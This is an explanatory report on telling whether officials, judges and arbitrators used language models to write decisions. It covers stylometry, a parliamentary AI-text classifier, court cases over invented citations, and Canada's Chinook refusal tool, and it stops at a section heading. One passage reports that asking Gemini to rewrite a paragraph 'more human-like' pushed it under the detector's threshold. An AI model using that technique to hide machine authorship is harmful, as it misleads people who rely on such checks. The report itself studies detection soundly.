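| which | 0.40% (0.10) | 0.30% (−1) | 0.45% (+0.5) | 0.50% (+1) |
| but | 0.30% (0.10) | 0.40% (+1) | 0.20% (−1) | 0.25% (−0.5) |

The new letter differs from the officer's earlier ones by 1.5, 2 and 1.5 standard deviations, so Delta is 1.67. It differs from the model's letters by 0.5 on each word, so Delta is 0.5. The letter is much closer to the model's letters, but Delta only ranks the candidates the auditor has thought of. If a new colleague drafted the letter, the model could still be the closest candidate.

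Real studies compare the frequencies of dozens or hundreds of words, and they need texts longer than most refusal letters. A 300-word letter would contain about one "but". A second "but" would raise the word's frequency by 0.33 percentage points, which is more than three standard deviations in this example.

Rarer expressions can also identify a writer when several occur together. Mikros recounts how twelve of them, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to earlier writings by Ted Kaczynski. In a newer method, a language model learns the distinguishing features itself. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. All these methods need earlier writing by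 a known author, and Stropkay and colleagues had whole books to train on.

### Law clerks as hidden authors

Each justice of the US Supreme Court can employ four law clerks, mostly recent graduates who stay for a year. Clerks draft many of the opinions that justices sign, and the Court doesn't disclose which ones. Anyone trying to find out has the same problem as someone who suspects machine drafting, because in both cases the named author may not have written the text.

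Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Judicial Ghostwriting*, reasoned that a justice who writes alone should have a steadier style than one who relies on a changing group of clerks. They counted 63 function words in the Court's majority opinions and calculated a variability score, V, for each justice. For every word in every opinion, they compared the actual count with the count they would expect if the justice always used the word at the same rate:

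V = [sum of (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count] ÷ [63 × (number of opinions − 1)]

The sum also includes a single count of all words not on the list. If the opinions differ only by chance, V should be about 1.

If the function word "which" appears 9 times in one 1,000-word opinion and 11 times in another, the expected count is 10 in each and V for that word is 0.2. If it appears 4 times in one and 16 times in the other, V is 7.3.

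The results fitted the history of clerks' work fairly well. V was low and stable in the first half of the twentieth century, when clerks did mostly administrative work, and began rising in the 1950s, when they took on more of the drafting. It rose from 2.66 for the Court of 1910–1921 to 3.59 for that of 2005–2009. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote opinions in longhand, had the lowest score of any justice, 1.78. Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy had the highest among the recent justices, at 3.85 and 3.73. As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon scored two appeals judges known for writing their own opinions, Richard Posner (2.60) and Frank Easterbrook (2.42).

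*Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions* (2011), a companion paper by Rosenthal and Yoon, showed that pooling texts by different authors usually raises V. But William Rehnquist had the lowest V (3.01) of the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005, even though, by his own account, clerks wrote the first draft in almost all of his cases and the Court sometimes published a draft almost unchanged. *War and Peace*, which has one author, scored about 2.7 on its own, above both Posner and Easterbrook.

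Length is a more serious problem. Rosenthal and Yoon chose V partly because it should not depend on how long the opinions are, but that holds only if the underlying style is constant. If the two opinions in the example were twice as long, with 8 and 32 uses of "which", V would double to 14.5 even though the style would be no more variable. Supreme Court opinions roughly doubled in length over the century, from an average of 2,051 words to 4,261. A crude correction is to divide the part of V above 1 by the average length.

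| Judge | V | Average words per opinion | (V − 1) per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterbrook | 2.42 | 2,400 | 0.59 |
| Posner | 2.60 | 2,714 | 0.59 |
| Rehnquist | 3.01 | 3,458 | 0.58 |
| Scalia | 3.08 | 4,317 | 0.48 |
| Kennedy | 3.73 | 5,061 | 0.54 |
| O'Connor | 3.85 | 4,878 | 0.58 |

On this measure, O'Connor's opinions vary no more than those of the two judges who write their own, and the Court's long-term trend reverses, falling from 0.81 to 0.61. The correction is probably too large, because some variation occurs within an opinion and averages out in longer ones. Kennedy still scores higher than Antonin Scalia, who had a reputation for taking part in first drafts. But the century-long rise is much weaker evidence of ghostwriting than it first appears.

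### Clerk drafts that a judge identified

Rosenthal and Yoon acknowledged that they could not verify V as a measure of reliance on clerks, because chambers keep their drafting secret. Judge Easterbrook gave them a way to test stylometry directly. He lets each clerk draft one opinion, usually towards the end of the clerk's year, and he agreed to identify these opinions after the researchers had guessed which they were.

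In *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship*, Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon (2012) ranked Judge Easterbrook's opinions within each year by how unusual they were, using function words, rare words, punctuation and a measure based on the 100 most common words. To test the method, they planted one opinion by another judge of the same court in each of 26 years. The planted opinions ranked at the 26th percentile on average, where lower means more unusual and guessing would give 50. In eight of the years, the planted opinion ranked as the most unusual.

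The method did much worse on the clerks, whose drafts ranked at about the 45th percentile, barely better than guessing. Bodwin and colleagues then retrained it on clerk drafts from half of the years and tested it on the other half. The average rank improved to the 40th percentile, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Easterbrook's clerks had spent months learning the judge's style, and Easterbrook edited what they wrote. A visa officer who corrects a machine's draft could hide its origin in the same way, and so could an office that gives a model its old letters to imitate. Mikros reviews studies in which stylometry could still distinguish models' literary imitations from the real authors' work, but those studies tested models that are now old, and literary authors have more distinctive styles than visa officers.

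Authorship is even harder to identify when a text has several editors. In *Ghostwriters on the court*, Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman (2002) looked for individual clerks' styles in first drafts from the chambers of Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall. Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to clerks, while Powell had several clerks work on each opinion. According to Rosenthal and Yoon, the clerks' styles were easier to identify in Marshall's drafts.

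None of these studies could show who decided the cases. A clerk may write every word of an opinion after the justice has chosen the winner and explained why, or after persuading the justice whom to choose, and the frequency of "which" would be the same in both cases. Posner, whom the companion paper quotes, thought Americans did not care who wrote opinions "provided the judges decide the outcome". Rehnquist wanted justices to control the explanation as well. Stylometry can provide some evidence about who worded the explanation, but it can't show whether the justice controlled it.

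V would also be hard to interpret if the hidden author were a machine. Mikros reports that language models tend to write more standardised prose than people do. An office's letters might therefore become less variable if one model wrote all of them, but more variable if it wrote half.

### Language models in two parliaments

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied written statements to the UK Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish Riksdag. They used texts from 2014 to 2020 (to mid-2021 in Sweden) as a human baseline, then tested 4,209 British texts from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish texts from autumn 2021 to April 2026.

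For each language, they had Google's Gemini summarise 1,400 of the old texts. In a new session, Gemini wrote a full text from each summary, as a politician might from a list of key points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote another 1,400 texts, in English only. The British training set combined 1,400 human texts with 700 from each model, and the Swedish one combined 1,400 human texts with the 1,400 from Gemini.

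The classifier adds up weights for single words and pairs of adjacent words:

score = constant + sum of (weight × value) over the words and pairs in the text

A positive score classifies a text as machine-written. Each word's weight starts as its count in machine text minus its count in human text, divided by the total of the two. A word with 30 uses in machine text and 10 in human text would start at +0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Because the score is a sum, anyone accused because of it can see how much each word contributed, which the leading commercial detectors do not allow.

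One machine-written paragraph scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" lowered the score to 8.8, and replacing several more words lowered it to 2.9, which still indicated machine authorship. But when Suvanto and colleagues asked Gemini to make the paragraph more human-like, it produced shorter versions that scored about −0.3.

The classifier was right on 95% of English paragraphs and 97% of Swedish paragraphs held back from training, with false positive rates of 6.2% and 4.3%. If errors were independent, a human-written British statement with twelve paragraphs would have a 54% chance of at least one false flag. Suvanto and colleagues therefore counted a paragraph only if it had at least 30 words and a score well away from zero (at least 5 in English and 7 in Swedish). They also scored each text as a whole.

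| UK year | Whole text flagged | Any paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | Any paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.47% | 9.43% |

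The earliest period in each country predates ChatGPT, so its flags are almost certainly false positives. Tests on whole texts produced only one such flag in each country. Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for chatbot names and related terms, and found that none disclosed the use of a model. The guidelines that recommend disclosure are not binding.

The Swedish rise in whole-text flags is hard to attribute to chance. The British rise is less certain, because the published percentages imply that the 2.12% for 2026 is fewer than ten statements. The British paragraph results involve about 50 statements in 2026, but their false positive rate is higher. If that rate stayed at its 2021 level, about 13% of the 2026 statements contained a machine-written paragraph, or somewhat more if the classifier missed any.

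The British paragraph rate rose by half in 2022, although ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year. The numbers are small, roughly 18 statements in 2021 and 27 in 2022, so the rise may be chance. It could also mean that human prose was moving away from the 2014–2020 baseline.

The growth over time may also be somewhat exaggerated. All the machine texts in the training set came from recent models, so the classifier may recognise a machine text from 2026 more easily than one written with the ChatGPT of 2023.

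### Other reasons for a change of style

Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore measured function words across all Supreme Court decisions and found a "style of the time", meaning that justices write more like their contemporaries than like justices of distant periods. An old archive therefore becomes a worse baseline each year, even for an office that never uses a model.

A new house style can change wording suddenly. In the paragraph that Suvanto and colleagues edited, writing "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" added 4.8 points, nearly the whole threshold for flagging a British paragraph. A department that told its staff to spell out the name could push some human paragraphs over that threshold. House style is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though, because flags rose in two parliaments that write in different languages.

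New staff have a similar effect. Several officials may draft a statement issued under a minister's name, and those officials change. An office with forty writers also has a wide range of normal styles, so a machine's letters may fall well within that range. Comparing each officer's letters with their own earlier ones would be more sensitive, but the auditor would need to know who wrote each letter.

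Writers may also pick up phrases from model output, so an official could score as more machine-like while writing every sentence unaided. An auditor can partly distinguish this from machine drafting by looking at the spread of scores. Borrowed phrases should shift many writers' scores gradually. If only some letters are machine-drafted, those letters should score far from the old scores while the rest stay near them. Heavy editing of machine drafts would produce scores between the two groups.

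A judge who has never used a language model may still copy a model's sentences when adopting a party's account of the facts. In a random sample of 1,600 complaints filed in US federal courts, *Pro Se Automation* found that the share flagged as AI-generated was almost zero before the technology spread and more than 18% in 2026.

### Evidence on recent judgments

Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports on a survey in which more than 60% of responding federal judges said they had used AI for their work and 22.4% said they did so weekly or daily. The researchers asked 502 judges and 112 replied, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and the survey did not count how many opinions were written with AI. Clerks and interns can also use a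 model without the judge noticing, as happened with two opinions that federal judges withdrew in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025).

Stylometric evidence on the opinions themselves is thin. *The Bench-to-Bar AI Convergence* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 federal appellate opinions that found signs of AI drafting, including a narrower range of styles. But the article, published on a training company's marketing blog, does not name the researchers, explain their method or give an error rate, so it is not good evidence that machines wrote any of the opinions.

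*The Law as Language* (2026) provides some of the groundwork for a better study by describing the writing style of judges on the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases. Without such a description, an auditor can't tell whether a judge's new habits are unusual. The paper notes that little earlier work of this kind exists.

### The archive an auditor needs

To repeat the parliamentary study on refusal letters, an auditor would need several hundred letters from before November 2022, written by the same office about the same kind of case. The letters would also have to be long enough. Rosenthal and Yoon excluded opinions of under 250 words, and Suvanto and colleagues excluded Swedish motions of under 2,000 characters. Many refusals may be shorter than both limits once the auditor removes the template wording.

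As with AI-text detectors, the auditor would also need some recent letters known to be human-written. Staff lists and the dates of template changes would help rule out innocent explanations, but the office holds nearly all of this material.

New officials have no archive of writing from their current post. University of Texas School of Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions* (2025) describes a model trained on 4,069 opinions to identify who wrote unsigned ones. For the four newest justices, the researchers had to add opinions from the lower courts where those justices had served. An officer hired in 2025 may never have written an official letter without a language model available.

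Someone who loses before a long-serving judge can often download hundreds of that judge's earlier rulings and compare them with the new one, though Easterbrook's clerks show how easily an edited draft can go undetected. A visa applicant or insurance customer would have to pool letters with other recipients to make a similar comparison, and few people keep old refusal letters.

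## Court rulings and arbitration awards challenged as machine-written

People who lose a case and suspect that a language model wrote the ruling usually start with the ruling, the case file and what they noticed during the case. Some point to how the ruling reads and how quickly it arrived. Others look for statements that anyone can check, such as a citation to a case that does not exist, and they have done much better in court.

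### Style and speed in LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia brought a claim against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, arguing that its monopoly had raised the prices he paid for computer games. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker who takes the place of a court, ruled for Valve in January 2025. LaPaglia's lawyer asked a federal court in California to set the award aside (Morrow, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*). American law allows this when an arbitrator has exceeded the powers given by the parties' contract. Morrow argued, among other things, that the contract promised a neutral arbitrator and written reasons, and that the arbitrator had delegated the job to AI.

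The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The last brief arrived on 23 December 2024, and the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days later, on the day he was due to leave for the Galapagos. He had told the parties he wanted to finish before the trip. Writing about two pages a day over Christmas is fast but possible for a person, especially one who started drafting during the hearing. The trip gave the arbitrator a reason to hurry, which could explain either using a model or writing badly without one.

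During a break, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. Even without evidence from the award's text, the remark makes it slightly more likely that he used ChatGPT to write the award, because he evidently had the tool and liked it. But by the end of 2024 the same was true of many professionals, and most of them would see using it for a club article as different from using it for an award.

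Morrow's better evidence was in the text of the award, which stated without a source that the gaming platform Roblox was innovating with "more mature content like horror elements". Morrow objected that Roblox is a children's game with no horror elements, and that nobody had mentioned any at the hearing. The first objection is wrong, because users publish their own games on Roblox and popular ones include horror games such as *Doors*. The arbitrator may have picked up a true statement outside the hearing, from a website, a relative or a chatbot.

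Another unsourced sentence is more suspicious. According to the award, Sony and Microsoft had formed a partnership on cloud gaming "just last year". They announced it in May 2019, so the phrase would have been right in 2020 but was badly out of date in January 2025. The sentence looks copied from an older text. Language models often repeat old text as though it were current, but a person with an old article open could make the same mistake. Either way, LaPaglia had a fair complaint, because he never had a chance to answer facts the arbitrator gathered privately.

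Finally, a law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph. ChatGPT answered that the awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralizations suggested AI. This answer is almost worthless as evidence, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT gets such questions wrong and the clerk had picked a paragraph that already looked odd. Awkward, incoherent prose is, if anything, more typical of a rushed person than of a language model.

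The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* quotes Valve's reply, which dismissed the ChatGPT query as LaPaglia's "only purported evidence". Valve added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyers for submitting cases invented by AI. It also pointed out that the petition quoted an 1853 Virginia case for words that do not appear in it. The blog traced the words to an editor's note printed alongside the case in an old volume, so a person could have produced the petition's own false quotation by misreading the page. According to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Valve also made the general point that people, too, write oddly and get facts wrong.

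In December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 required for jurisdiction. She did not comment on the AI allegation. Morrow's evidence makes it fairly plausible that a model helped with the paragraphs about the games market, but gives little reason to think that a model decided Valve should win.

### Detector output as evidence

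A purpose-built detector would have given better evidence than ChatGPT. In independent tests, the best commercial detectors have rarely flagged human writing as machine-written, but those tests have not included judgments or arbitration awards.

A Colombian court relied on a detector in its ruling AP760-2026, and the same detector then flagged that ruling. The judges would know whether a model had helped to write it or the detector had wrongly flagged human legal prose, but a reader could not tell from the flag. If the judges wrote every word, the false positive is a good reason to doubt the flag they had relied on. One false positive does not establish an error rate, but the court could have measured the detector's error rate on its own rulings from before ChatGPT.

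The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* set the test American federal courts use to decide whether to admit an expert's technique. A judge considers whether anyone has tested the technique, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, how often it errs and whether standards govern its use. Asking ChatGPT for an opinion would fail on nearly every count, because it has no known error rate or set procedure and the same question may get a different answer the next day.

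Commercial detectors have a better chance, because independent researchers have published error rates for several of them. An opposing lawyer would ask for the error rate on arbitration awards, at the threshold the expert used, and for an explanation of how the detector reached its score. The expert could answer the first question by testing the detector on old awards. The second is harder to answer because commercial detectors give little more than the score.

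Even a perfect detector would not have shown that the arbitrator gave up the decision, which Morrow also had to prove.

### Invented authorities in a Quebec award

A citation is easier to check than a writing style. Canadian courts give each decision a unique number, called a neutral citation, so anyone can look it up and see whether it leads to the case named.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award on this kind of evidence. A care centre had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the centre had missed a 90-day deadline in its agreement by about two and a half years. He cited an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award to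 support the deadline.

None of the five authorities in the arbitrator's own reasoning existed. The numbers for the three court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal publisher confirmed that it had no such arbitration award. The closest real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in a statute, whereas the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had cited the nonexistent award as approving a 30-day limit in a contract. The other references in Jeanniot's award appeared where it summarised the parties' arguments.

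The health authority objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil court needs only to find something more likely than not, and that the missing cases were enough evidence once someone had looked up the numbers, so an expert on language models would have added little.

A Quebec court cannot annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Sheehan instead based the annulment on the parties' right to a decision and reasons from Jeanniot personally, since they had chosen him from a list of ten names. An arbitrator may use assistants and research tools but must remain responsible for the reasons. Because every legal source cited was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

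Jeanniot gave a different account in an interview with a trade publication, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. He said he wrote the award himself, based on his own view of the facts and the contract, and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities. He admitted he had not checked them.

If this is true, a human chose the outcome and wrote most of the reasons. The machine would still have contributed more than footnotes, because several paragraphs of the award describe what the invented cases decided. The account is self-serving, but the five citations are equally consistent with it and with Sheehan's version, so they do not establish that Jeanniot delegated the decision.

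Sheehan's other argument is stronger because it holds on either account. Judges and arbitrators often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. If Jeanniot had looked up the cases, he would have found that they did not exist and might have changed his mind.

Jeanniot might also have found a real case. In rejecting the care centre's separate argument that the deadline was illegal, Sheehan cited a 2012 decision in which Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld a contractual deadline for giving notice of a claim. A better research tool could have supplied that case, and the care centre would then have had nothing to take to court, even though Jeanniot had done no more checking.

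### Invented plaintiffs in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors an appeals court later found in his order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. It also quoted four phrases that are not in the law and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

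The state's lawyers reported the errors two days later. They needed no legal database because they knew who had sued their client. The person a decision is about is often best placed to notice an invented fact, as when an applicant reads about robot panels in a refusal letter.

Wingate took the order off the public docket and replaced it with a corrected one. The replacement carried a 20 July stamp although Wingate had signed it on 22 July, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. When the state asked the court to restore the original, Wingate refused and described the errors as clerical.

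The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals decision, which Mississippi Today searched for that July and could not find. The news site consulted Christina Frohock, a law professor who studies AI in the legal system. The errors puzzled her, but she hesitated to attribute them to AI. Her caution was sensible at the time because a clerk who had mixed up two files could have put the wrong plaintiffs in an order, though a mix-up is a less plausible explanation for a citation to a nonexistent case.

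Three months later, in reply to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. He said that somebody had posted an early draft by mistake before the usual review. The clerk had used the tool to compile public information from the case file, and the order's errors were in that information.

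Wingate maintained that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the invented citations had not influenced the decision. The appeals court's opinion accuses the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the law. The panel could not tell how much of the reasoning came from AI, even after the admission that it had been used.

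In October 2026 the panel cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had gone on to issue and ordered a new judge to take the case. It cited both the fabrications and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. The panel could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, quotes a footnote in which the judges call themselves "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had done so. Anyone who finds an invented fact in an online decision can preserve the evidence by saving a copy before complaining.

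### Citation errors in FJL v TGO

Many wrong citations are human slips, so a long list of them is weaker evidence of machine authorship than it looks. In the South African case *FJL v TGO*, Wright (2026) rejected a father's appeal against an order keeping two children at their private school. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, had made the order. Shortly before the appeal hearing, the father's lawyers filed a list of errors in the ruling, and a senior law librarian confirmed them.

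Judge Ingrid Opperman, who wrote a separate opinion, listed the errors in a table with twelve entries. Nearly all involve real cases. The ruling cites some with the wrong number or court. Two entries concern *Knoop v Gupta*, for which the ruling cites the right volume of the law reports but gives page 88 instead of page 135, where the relevant judgment begins. Other entries concern quotations that the ruling attributes to the wrong judgment. Only *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* does not exist, and the ruling relied on it several times.

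Opperman's own opinion dates one case, *Incubeta Holdings v Ellis*, to 2014 in the table and 2024 in a footnote. That looks like a typing error and wouldn't suggest that Opperman used a chatbot. Several entries in the table could have the same explanation. The missing case, the misplaced quotations and the large number of errors in one ruling are harder to explain as typing errors.

A judge can also copy an invented case from a lawyer's brief, so a machine may have written the brief but not the ruling. Opperman ruled out this explanation. The ruling credited some of the references to the mother's junior lawyer, but both sides agreed that the lawyer had not supplied them. Opperman then called AI the most plausible explanation, at least for *Lubbe*, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. The other two judges declined to discuss AI.

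All three judges considered the order correct. Opperman decided the question afresh using real authorities and reached the same result, so the errors did not help the father.

### Chatbot text left in a judgment

A chatbot's remarks to its user are more direct evidence of machine authorship than a false citation. In 2025 an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a criminal conviction because the judge had left a chatbot's words in the written judgment. The chatbot had written that a re-edited section was ready to copy and paste.

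A line like that is very hard to explain innocently. It establishes that a model worded at least one section, which no detector or false citation can do, but it leaves open who decided that the defendant was guilty. The word "re-edited" suggests that someone gave the model an existing draft. The judge may have written that draft alone after reaching a verdict, or the model may have written it a few minutes earlier.

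The trace is also the easiest to remove, because anyone who reads the judgment through before signing it will delete the line. It therefore remains only in judgments that nobody read through before they were signed.

### What an invented citation proves

Language models invent citations because legal references follow a rigid format. A model trained on thousands of them can produce a plausible name, year and court number without looking anything up. The number may belong to a different case, as it did for all three court decisions in the Quebec award.

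People who get a citation wrong have usually transposed digits, misremembered a name or copied from the wrong line, and a reader can generally work out which case they meant. A useful first test is therefore to look for a real case whose citation could have been garbled in this way. Most of the South African errors clearly correspond to a real case. The Quebec ones apparently do not, except for the arbitration award whose number resembles that of a real decision. The test isn't conclusive, because models also garble references to real cases.

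An invented citation is good evidence that a model was involved when people rarely make the same error. Suppose a model supplied some of the authorities in 5% of 10,000 rulings, and 10% of those rulings contain an invented case that nobody caught. Suppose 0.1% of the other rulings also contain one, because of bad notes or a false reference in a lawyer's brief. These made-up rates illustrate how the evidence changes as models improve.

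| Model-assisted rulings with an invented case | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Model-assisted rulings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | about 10 | 84% | 450 |
| 1% | 5 | about 10 | 34% | 495 |

In the first row, an invented case is strong evidence that a model helped with a ruling, but only a tenth of the rulings in which a model helped contain one. Finding no invented case lowers the probability that a model helped only slightly, from 5% to 4.5%. In the second row, the models, or the people checking them, make a tenth as many errors, so invented cases identify fewer of these rulings, and any invented case is more likely to have come from a person.

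Several invented cases in one ruling are much stronger evidence of machine authorship than a single one, unless they all came from the same bad source. All five cases were invented here, so it is unsurprising that Sheehan felt no need for an expert.

Better checking removes the errors that reveal machine authorship as effectively as a better model does. After the Mississippi order, Wingate required a second clerk to review every draft and had staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. These rules protect the parties from invented law. But if a clerk drafted the next order with Perplexity and followed the rules carefully, the order would cite only real cases, and the parties would have no way of knowing that a machine had drafted it.

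A ruling may cite a real decision for something it does not say, and checking that each case exists will not catch this error. Catching it requires reading the cited cases. On the day Wingate withdrew the Mississippi order, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misstated the outcomes of cases and contained false quotations, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had machine help, so a misdescription is weaker evidence of machine help than an invented case.

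### How many judges use AI

The 5% in the example is invented because nobody knows the real figure. The best information about American federal judges is still Northwestern University's December 2025 survey. More than 60% of respondents had used AI in their work, but only 22% of the random sample replied.

If the judges who did not reply resemble those who did, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If they differ, the error could be far larger. The share among all 502 judges would be roughly 13% if none of those who did not reply use AI, and about 91% if all of them do. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey cannot rule out most of the values between them.

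The question also covered much more than authorship. The listed tools included AI features in the standard legal databases, so a judge who had once tried an AI-assisted search counted as a user. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Invented cases get into rulings through research, but a judge who uses a tool to find cases, reads them and writes the opinion alone has not produced machine-written reasons.

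Judges reported somewhat more use by others in their chambers, and about 40% said staff used AI for legal research. This may be an undercount, because judges can report only the use that staff mention. About 20% of the judges formally prohibited AI and another 17.6% discouraged it, which gives clerks a reason not to disclose using it. About 24% had no official policy, and a third permitted or encouraged AI use.

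Based on the survey, the judge or a clerk behind any given federal ruling has quite likely used an AI tool at some point. The survey does not estimate the chance that a model wrote any part of that ruling. Its figures also do not apply to arbitrators, judges in other countries or officials who decide hundreds of cases a week.

### Remedies

Courts disagree about how much an invented authority should matter. The Supreme Court of India, which Opperman quotes at length, takes the strictest position. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank* (2026), it set aside a tribunal's decision and declared that any decision must be set aside if even "an iota of fake or hallucinated material" enters the decision-making, whether or not the material affected the result.

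The Indian rule helps the losing party, who has to show only that an authority is fake, without proving how the judge produced the decision. But it also sets aside correct decisions. In *FJL v TGO*, it would have led to more litigation over an order that three appeal judges thought was right, while two children waited to learn where they would go to school.

Sheehan preferred to weigh each case individually, and thought an award might survive if the arbitrator had made only minor use of AI or if the false references concerned a side issue. Sheehan added that a decision might also stand on an ordinary appeal, where the reviewing court can ask whether the result was legally correct. English courts would probably make a similar inquiry. Mayer Brown explains that a party challenging an award in England must show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without the irregularity.

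French law puts more weight on who made the decision. Only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator in France, and Mayer Brown suggests that a court could annul an award if a party proved that AI had effectively made the decision. An invented citation would rarely prove this, since it is evidence about the reasons given rather than about who decided the case.

Annulment usually gives the losing party only another hearing. The care centre in Quebec has to argue about the same missed deadline before a new arbitrator, and may well lose again. Sometimes a court can intervene before the original proceedings end. Opperman describes a South African case, *Molawa v Matjhabeng Local Municipality*, in which a court paused disciplinary proceedings because the official in charge had cited cases that did not exist.

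Penalties for the decision-maker are rarer. The American appeals court imposed none on Wingate, although lawyers who cite invented cases often have to pay fines. Opperman referred the South African acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, explains that Opperman did this partly because it is unclear who disciplines acting judges.

In the United States the losing party cannot usually sue the judge for damages either. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man alleged that a Nevada state judge had left a ruling entirely to AI. He argued that the ruling was therefore not a judge's act and that judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions, should not apply. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected the argument in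 2026. Immunity depends on the kind of act, and issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI.

Immunity also removes a possible way to get evidence. In an ordinary lawsuit, the man could have demanded drafts and chatbot records from the other side. The parties in Mississippi asked the court for an explanation but got none until a senator also asked.

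## Template wording in Canadian visa and immigration refusals

Canadian immigration officers give many applicants the same reasons for refusal in the same words. In refusals of temporary visas and permits, much of this wording probably comes from Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that IRCC has used since 2018 and that contains no AI. Some lawyers, however, infer from the repetition that AI wrote or made the decisions.

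### What Chinook does

IRCC stores applications in a database that spreads each file across several screens, which load slowly on poor internet connections. IRCC's *Processing aids* explains that staff built Chinook in Microsoft Excel to show the main information in one window. One part of the tool arranges details such as age and marital status in columns. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which an officer can adapt to the applicant, as the Federal Court (2024) explained in *Mehrara v. Canada*. IRCC then imports the decision and reasons into the database.

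Officers can view many applications at once in Chinook. When they open it, they see a warning that the tool does not replace reviewing documents, and an instruction to write an individual note if the "refusal notes generator" does not give their actual reasons. A court affidavit disclosed this message, which the legal blog Meurrens on Immigration quotes.

Chinook gives officers stock sentences that somebody wrote in advance, so a dentist and a farmer get identical wording when an officer picks the sentence about weak family ties for both. By contrast, a predictive model, like the one IRCC uses to sort visitor visa applications, applies patterns from past cases to new ones, and a generative model composes new text and may word the same point differently each time.

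Chinook can display output from other software, including notes from IRCC's analytics tools. It also shows keywords officers have entered, which may indicate a suspected fraud trend or a wedding that makes an application urgent. A predictive model may therefore have processed an application that an officer viewed in Chinook, but the use of Chinook is not evidence that one did.

A person wrote the sentences in a Chinook refusal and an officer chose the outcome, so calling the refusal machine-written is misleading. However, nobody may have checked whether the sentences fitted the applicant.

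### Why lawyers suspected automation

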